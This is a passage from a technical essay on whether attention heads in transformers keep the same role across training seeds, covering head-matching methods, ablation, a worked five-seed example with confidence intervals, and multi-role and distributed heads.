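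The evidence for even the more cautious claim is weak. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with sixteen heads, beyond about ±0.50. The contrast with early layers is also weak evidence, because a first layer in which every head has a stability near 1.0 has almost no variation in stability to correlate with anything.

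Redundancy could also produce a negative correlation. If a layer has several heads with the same pattern, each is easy to match in another run, and removing one does little harm because the others can replace it. A head with a rare pattern is harder to match and harder to replace. A head that mostly attends to the first token may also match well and do very little. In these cases, the unstable heads have larger single-head ablation effects even if instability is unrelated to how much the model uses them. Ablating groups of similar heads together would help separate the two explanations. Repeating the analysis with each of the fifty runs as the anchor would reduce the noise.

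Evidence from neurons suggests instead that components that recur across training runs matter more. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, zeroed the roughly 5% of neurons that had close counterparts in another of their five GPT-2 small models. This changed the predictions far more than zeroing the other neurons did, with the largest effect in the first layer. The paper reports that removing all the other neurons produced minimal change. That would be remarkable for 95% of a model's neurons, so the result needs an independent check. Heads that recur across runs also may not matter in the same way as neurons.

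### Matching by output, weights or ablation effects

Two heads with the same attention pattern can affect the model's output differently. For example, one may raise the probability of the token it attends to while the other lowers it. A researcher who wants to match heads by what they do therefore has to compare their outputs as well as their attention patterns.

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, matched heads by their outputs in five BERT models trained from different seeds. To compare two models, they took each head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the others, and correlated each of its dimensions with every dimension of each head's output in the other model. For each pair of heads, they found the pairing of dimensions with the highest total correlation. They used these totals as similarity scores to match the heads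 one-to-one.

They tested the matching by averaging the weights of two models. Averaging works badly if the corresponding parts are in different places. The table gives the largest rise in loss along the path from one model to the other, averaged over the ten pairs of models:

| How the attention heads were aligned | Rise in loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Same head number, with each head's internal order adjusted | 4.13 | 0.20 |
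| Free one-to-one matching of heads | 3.71 | 0.23 |

Free matching did best, as expected if the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The improvement is modest compared with the standard errors, and a rise of 3.71 is still large. After alignment, the average correlation between matched internal values was no higher than 0.3. This may be partly due to the method, because equivalent heads can differ by more than the order of their internal values. One head can store any reversible mixture of the other's values, provided its output matrix undoes the mixing.

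Matching by weights can avoid this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) compares heads through two combined matrices, one made from the query and key weights and one from the value and output weights. Mixing dimensions within a head changes neither matrix, and the second captures what the head writes. But both matrices act on the residual stream, so the comparison makes sense only if the two models' streams are aligned, which the method does with a rotation. Verma and Elbayad tried a simpler alignment that only reordered the stream's dimensions. It made merging worse than leaving the streams as they were in the original BERT models, but helped slightly in versions fine-tuned for classification tasks.

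*Functional Equivalence in Attention* and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) first pair the heads, then align the internals of the paired heads. These methods are meant for aligning or merging whole models, so they match every head even when no good match exists. A researcher using them to compare heads' roles would need to set a minimum similarity and leave heads below it unmatched.

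Heads can also be sorted into types without pairing them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked an estimate of the complexity of each head's weights through training, and grouped heads whose curves had similar shapes. The groups also applied to three further seeds, with some exceptions, such as a previous-token head that was grouped with heads attending to the current token. Every seed had at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but the number of each sometimes differed between seeds, so one-to-one matching would have forced some of these heads into bad pairs.

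Researchers could match heads by their ablation effects. They would ablate each head in both models on the same 1,000 inputs and record the effect on each input. A head from one model and a head from the other are candidates for a match if their effects rise and fall together across the inputs. The two models don't need to share directions in the residual stream, because this method compares heads by how ablating them affects each model.

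But the profile has the weaknesses of ablation. If another head can take over, the effects may be so small that the list is mostly noise. Heads that work in series are also hard to tell apart, because removing either one spoils the same predictions. In the invented table of three training seeds, L1H3 in the first model and L0H2 in the third could have nearly identical profiles even if one is an induction head and the other a previous-token head. Their attention patterns on a repeated block would distinguish them, because the induction head attends 49 positions back and the previous-token head attends one position back.

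## How can a stable role be told from a stable head?

Two training runs can agree in several senses when they are said to have "the same" head. Suppose that L1H3 is the induction head in one model and a researcher trains the model again from another seed. From strongest to weakest, the researcher might claim:

1. Same address: L1H3 is the induction head in the second model too.
2. Same layer: the second model has its induction head in the same layer, under any number.
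3. Same role: the second model has an induction head somewhere.
4. Same behaviour: the second model completes repetitions just as well, perhaps by another mechanism.

Each claim implies the ones below it but not the ones above. Equal accuracy supports only the fourth claim, and a matching attention pattern is not enough to establish the third if the head contributes little to the predictions.

In standard transformers trained from independent initial weights, heads with the same number have the same role only as often as expected by chance. They can share a role across fine-tuned versions of one model, because the heads already have their roles when fine-tuning begins. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports that matching heads by number worked well even when the versions were fine-tuned on different datasets.

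When a task has several solutions, either the third or the fourth claim can be true while the other is false. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied strings of balanced brackets and found that transformers can reach a nearly optimal loss with many different attention patterns, some of which have no obvious interpretation. Two such models could have the same loss but no heads that share a role, however roles are defined.

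### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Trott asks the same question about whole circuits and borrows an answer from neuroscience. No two brains are identical, so researchers compare cells across animals by what they do, when they develop and what they connect to. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for parts of language models:

- Functional: the parts meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they are.
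- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth in models of different sizes.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relational: they interact with other parts in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, but agreement on the others strengthens the case that two circuits are the same. Trott's essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives a causal version of the functional test, which two circuits pass if removing each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.

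Functional agreement proves more when the definition of the function is stricter. If the definition requires only that the head attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, a head could meet it by matching tokens or by counting positions. The relational axis can distinguish the two, because only a head that matches tokens needs information from a previous-token head.

### Previous-token heads in nine seeds of four models

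Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, using nine training seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was its average attention from each token to the one before:

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁

where the sum runs from the second token to the last. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and Trott scored every head at sixteen checkpoints.

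In all four model sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply around step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

Position varied more. In Pythia-14M, the highest-scoring heads were in layer 3 or layer 4 (Trott's numbering), depending on the seed. Across the four sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The word-sense heads in the same nine Pythia-14M runs were split between layers in a similar way, so the two studies may have found some of the same heads.

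The contrast between "when" and "where" is less clear-cut than it sounds. The developmental curve shows the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, and different heads could have that score at different times, so the curve shows when a model has a head of this kind but doesn't follow any one head. As in the word-sense study, the checkpoints near the rise are also too far apart to show small differences in timing between runs. The findings about position also depended on the measure. They did not hold when Trott divided each head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token, although the findings about timing did.

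Trott ran no ablations in this study and therefore calls the heads putative. Some of them may contribute little to the predictions. The study supports a claim about when an attention pattern appears in a model. Extending that claim to the heads' role would require ablations in all 36 models.

### A procedure for comparing seeds

A researcher who wants to know whether a role is stable can take five steps.

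Researchers should define the role before looking at the heads, because otherwise they may be tempted to stretch the definition until the top head in every seed fits. For induction, the definition might require that a head attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, however far back that copy is, that it raise the probability of the token it attends to, and that it depend on a previous-token head. Researchers should also decide in advance whether two heads that share the work count as filling the role.

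**2. Scoring every head in every model.** The score must not use the head's layer or index. The induction test on repeated random tokens meets this condition, and Nanda, in *Induction Mosaic*, applied it to every head in about 40 open-source models.

Deciding whether a head fills a role requires a cut-off score. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* divides a head's attention to the target by the attention the target would get if the head attended evenly to the other positions, and requires a ratio of at least 50 for induction. With one target in a context of 100 tokens, that means giving the target about 51% of the attention. With 50 tokens, no head could pass, because even one that gave the target all its attention would reach only 49. The cut-off also affects how many heads seem to fill a role. In Pythia 1B, three heads passed at 50, but the full set that mattered for copying had six, all of which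 would have passed at 30. The paper also scores heads on 500 randomly chosen targets per model to measure how high the ratio can get by chance.

Screening every head for the role in question is safer than assigning each head only the role it scores highest on. A head that gives most of its attention to the first token may still do some induction, which the second method would miss. Matching heads by similarity can suggest further candidates, but a match doesn't show whether a head meets the role's definition.

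The third step is to ablate the candidates in every seed, both one at a time and together, and compare the effects with those of ablating other heads from the same layers. Each ablation should also be tested on an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads of Llama-3.2-3B in the circuits for all six tasks it examined. One of them, L4H10, gave 76% of its attention from the final position to the start-of-text token. Ablating a head like that can have a large effect on copying even if the head's role isn't specific to copying.

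**4. The test set should include inputs on which rival mechanisms give different answers.** If two mechanisms agree on every test input, we can't tell them apart by their predictions, no matter how many inputs we use.

**5. A study should report agreement on address and on role separately.** A single "stability" figure would mix arbitrary differences in how heads are numbered with real differences in what they do.

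### Inputs that separate two mechanisms

The fourth step is the easiest to leave out, and induction has a well-studied alternative. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained small transformers on sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed its first appearance. In training, ℓ irrelevant tokens came before the first trigger and another ℓ came between the copied token and the second trigger. A model can therefore solve the task like an induction head, by looking for the first trigger, or it can use a positional shortcut, because the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2 when the second trigger is at position T.

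Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so Kawata and colleagues separated them by moving the first trigger to make the two gaps unequal. An induction head still finds the right token, while the shortcut picks the one halfway along. They also counted how often the model gave the shortcut's answer, which is more informative than a drop in accuracy because a model can fail on unfamiliar sequences for many reasons.

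They proved that the choice between the two depends on how varied the gaps are in training. If a gap of length ℓ has probability q(ℓ), the relevant quantity is

R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ]

A low R leads to an induction head and a high R to the shortcut. If every gap has length 3, R is 1. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally likely, it is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

The model learns a different positional rule from each gap length but the same induction rule from all of them, so varying the gap length splits the shortcut's strength among many rules. The critical value of R falls in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the model has to learn the induction rule for each trigger.

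The proof covers one simplified attention layer, whose input already includes the identity of the previous token, after each weight matrix has been trained for one large step. The weights start at zero, so the theory doesn't model differences between training seeds. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way showed a similar but more gradual change. When the data are near the boundary, training with different seeds might plausibly produce different mechanisms, but the experiments did not test this.

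Another experiment did find that the seed matters. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. They trained each of eighteen combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay fifteen times, pairing each of five seeds for the initial weights with each of three for the data order. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could learn either to check the nesting or to count the brackets.

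All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(", they fell into distinct groups. Some checked the nesting, others only counted brackets, and a few one-layer models classified strings by the first bracket. Models with two or three layers could learn either to check nesting or to count, depending on the seed and the other settings.

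The attention patterns helped predict which rule a model had learned. In a string read from left to right, the nesting is broken wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Some heads attended to those places, while others attended to places in the same state as the final bracket, broken or unbroken. Both kinds were more common in models that checked the nesting. Li and colleagues made all the heads attend evenly to every earlier token. On the decisive strings, this lowered the accuracy of models with the first kind of head and raised the accuracy of models with the second. Surprisingly, the second kind worked against the nesting rule, even though it was a reliable sign that a model had learned it. Mean ablation and ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern.

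On strings like those in training, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on the two kinds of string were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablated heads only on training-like strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered, so step 3 has to be repeated on the inputs chosen in step 4.

### Five seeds of the sixteen-head model

In a hypothetical example of these steps, a researcher trains the two-layer model, with eight heads per layer, from five independent seeds. The training sequences, like the test, repeat a block of 50 tokens, so the token to copy is always 49 positions back. In all five models, the strongest head is in the second layer.

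The researcher then varies the distance by inserting 1 to 20 unrelated tokens between the two blocks and removing the same number from the end, so that no sequence is longer than those in training. The token to copy is now 50 to 69 positions back.

| Training seed | Strongest head | Its ablation effect | Next-largest effect in the layer | Attention to the right token, fixed distance | Attention to the right token, varied distance |
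|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1H3 | 2.60 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | L1H6 | 2.45 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3 | L1H1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4 | L1H6 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5 | L1H0 | 2.55 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

At the fixed distance, all five heads pass the attention test. Seed 3's strongest head has an unusually small effect, but it shares its role with L1H4, which has the second-largest effect in that seed and also attends to the right token. Removing both heads raises the loss by 2.65 nats, while removing any of the fifteen pairs formed by the layer's other six heads raises it by no more than 0.12.

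Seed 5 looks normal until the distance between the blocks varies. Its loss then rises from 0.38 to 8.2 nats, which is worse than guessing. L1H0 still attends 49 positions back, so with seven extra tokens between the blocks, it copies the token seven places after the right one, and the model usually predicts that token. Removing all the previous-token heads in the first layer raises the loss at the fixed distance by more than 2 nats in each of the first four models but by only 0.04 in the fifth, because L1H0 counts positions and doesn't need those heads.

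The report on the five seeds would then read:

- Address: the five runs form ten pairs, and one pair (seeds 2 and 4) has the same top head number. Chance predicts 10 × 1/8 = 1.25.
- Layer: all five top heads are in the second layer. For the four induction heads this is no discovery, since the two-step mechanism needs a second layer.
- Role: four of the five models have an induction mechanism, and in one of the four, two heads share it.
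- Behaviour: all five models complete repetitions at the fixed distance, and four do so when it varies.

Without varying the distance, the researcher would have reported the same role in all five seeds. If the definition had required a single head with an effect above 1 nat, seed 3 would have failed and the count would have been three. The researcher therefore has to decide how to treat work shared between heads before counting seeds.

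### How many seeds are enough?

Four out of five is 80%, but five runs say little about how often training produces the role. The usual exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs between two extreme rates that the result only just fails to rule out. At the lower limit, the chance of four or more successes in five runs is 2.5%:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.28

At the upper limit, the chance of four or fewer is 2.5%:

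1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

So the true rate could be from about 28% to 99%. With 40 successes in 50 runs, which is also 80%, the interval would be 66% to 90%.

A perfect record is less reassuring than it looks. If a fraction r of all training runs are exceptions, n runs in a row show none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest exception rate that the record allows at 95% confidence:

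r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an exception | Highest exception rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if all five invented models had contained an induction head, almost half of all seeds might produce something else. With nine runs, the number Trott had at each size, that share could still be more than a quarter. Testing each model on more inputs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it only measures the same five models more precisely. The ten pairs aren't ten independent observations either, since each run appears in four of them.

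For two-layer models, ablating heads in the fifty published runs from *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* would give a much narrower range. But the resulting rate would apply only to new seeds of the same architecture, trained on the same kind of data with the same settings. More runs of this kind would not show what would happen if the distances in training were more varied.

### Heads with several roles

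Real heads often have more than one role, whereas each head discussed so far has had at most one. Even in a small attention-only model, one head can act as a previous-token head in some contexts and as an induction head in others.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, across a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had identified as helping to measure line width, attends from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front. The internal vectors for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so they are fairly confident that the head does three unrelated things.

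Another head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It appeared to find and copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, and choosing an answer is one example of this. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single, general function, but they had only a handful of examples and no description precise enough to test.

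These two heads would cause different problems in a comparison between seeds. A head with three jobs in one model may correspond to three separate heads in another, so it has no single counterpart even though both models have all three roles. A head with one general job may look like two different heads if the researcher tests one model on multiple-choice questions and the other on dialogue. The remedy in both cases is to specify the inputs a claim covers. For example, "this head performs induction on repeated random tokens" can be true even if the head does something else on ordinary text.

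A label can also overstate what a head does in a small model. Rivière and Trott found that the chosen heads in Pythia-410M were much more robust to changes in their word-sense sentences than those in Pythia-14M. They suggest that the smaller model's heads perform simpler operations that happen to help with word senses. Yet ablation reduced performance about thirty times as much in the smaller model, so a larger effect did not mean that the label fitted better. The effect may have been smaller in Pythia-410M because it has other heads that overlap in function.

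### Roles spread over several heads

The opposite problem is a role spread across several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary evidence that this is common. They trained a second network to reproduce an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features. Each feature moves one kind of information and may draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

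The spreading also seemed to cross layers. Jermyn and colleagues described the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 both separately and together. Describing them together took roughly half as many active features for the same error. They chose these layers because both contained clear induction heads, which made shared work especially likely. They ask readers to treat all these results like a colleague's early findings at a lab meeting.

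If five heads share a role almost equally, the strongest one is not stable across seeds, and a change in its position means very little. It is more useful to compare the damage from removing all the heads that pass the test for the role. In the invented case, removing them all causes between 2.45 and 2.70 nats of damage in the first four seeds, while removing only the top head causes between 0.50 and 2.70.

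### Can the head's output carry the role to another prompt?

A more demanding test is to move a head's output into a prompt with a different correct answer. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head: removing it damages the behaviour, a simple classifier can read information about the task from its output, restoring its normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage, and moving its output to another prompt transfers the computation. The clock-arithmetic head described earlier passed the first three tests but failed the fourth.

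Across three models with seven or eight billion parameters, six heads and two groups of five heads passed the first three tests, including repair when their output was restored on the prompt tokens alone. All eight failed the fourth test. In five cases, moving the output either barely raised the log-probability of the other prompt's answer or lowered it. In the other three, a matched control had about the same effect.

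These heads may still carry a specific computation, despite the failed tests. Quirke ran the full test in only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and fixed templates. More seriously, the method may not have been able to detect a success. When Quirke inserted a known task vector into a prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect on a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite operation, which is closer to the situation in the failed tests.

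Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer from three seeds to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three models learned both operations perfectly. In one model, the residual stream at the position of the instruction held a compact signal for the operation. Adding the difference between the addition and subtraction signals switched the model to the other operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two models had no strong signal like this. The three models thus seem to have organised the same task in at least two ways, but the experiment covered the residual stream and does not identify the heads involved.

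In another experiment, on arithmetic with two operations, an inserted signal produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials. Quirke gives an upper limit of 10.9% for the true rate. The formula in the previous table would give 8.9%, because it puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side, while Quirke's interval puts 2.5% on each side.

The transfer test can easily be adapted to induction by taking the head's output at the last token of "fern drum salt fern" and inserting it at the last token of "oak lamp rice oak". If the head carries the token to copy, the probability of "drum" should rise. The control uses the output from "fern salt drum fern", which contains the same words, but the token to copy is "salt". If the probability of "drum" rises just as much, the head was only passing on which words had occurred. The source and target prompts must go through the same model, because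 another seed's residual stream uses different directions.

The head in seed 5 could also pass this transfer test, which checks what a head writes. That head does carry the token to copy, but the way it finds the token is faulty. Varying the distance tests what determines where a head attends, so a claim about the whole role needs both tests.

### Different heads, similar weak points

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues went beyond retraining and compared three open models from different families, with seven or eight billion parameters each. They studied retrieval heads, which find facts in a long text, using eight tasks that involve extracting facts from American companies' annual reports. For each task and model, they ranked the heads by their attention from the question, removed the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

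Within each model, removing the heads chosen for one task also damaged performance on many of the others, which suggests a shared pool of retrieval heads. After correcting for the number of heads removed, the damage done by removing each task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. Which tasks suffered most was more consistent between models, with 18 to 59% of the variation shared. Restoring the removed heads' outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring randomly chosen heads or others from the same layers did not.

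Anand and colleagues conclude that the models extract facts with different populations of heads but agree on which tasks are vulnerable. Of the four claims, this is closest to a shared role at different addresses. A simpler explanation for the shared vulnerabilities is that some tasks are harder, so any damage to retrieval pushes the models below what those tasks need. Checking whether the intact models are already less accurate or less confident on the vulnerable tasks would help test this. The three models also differ in much more than their seeds, so the low agreement between their heads can't be attributed to chance in training.
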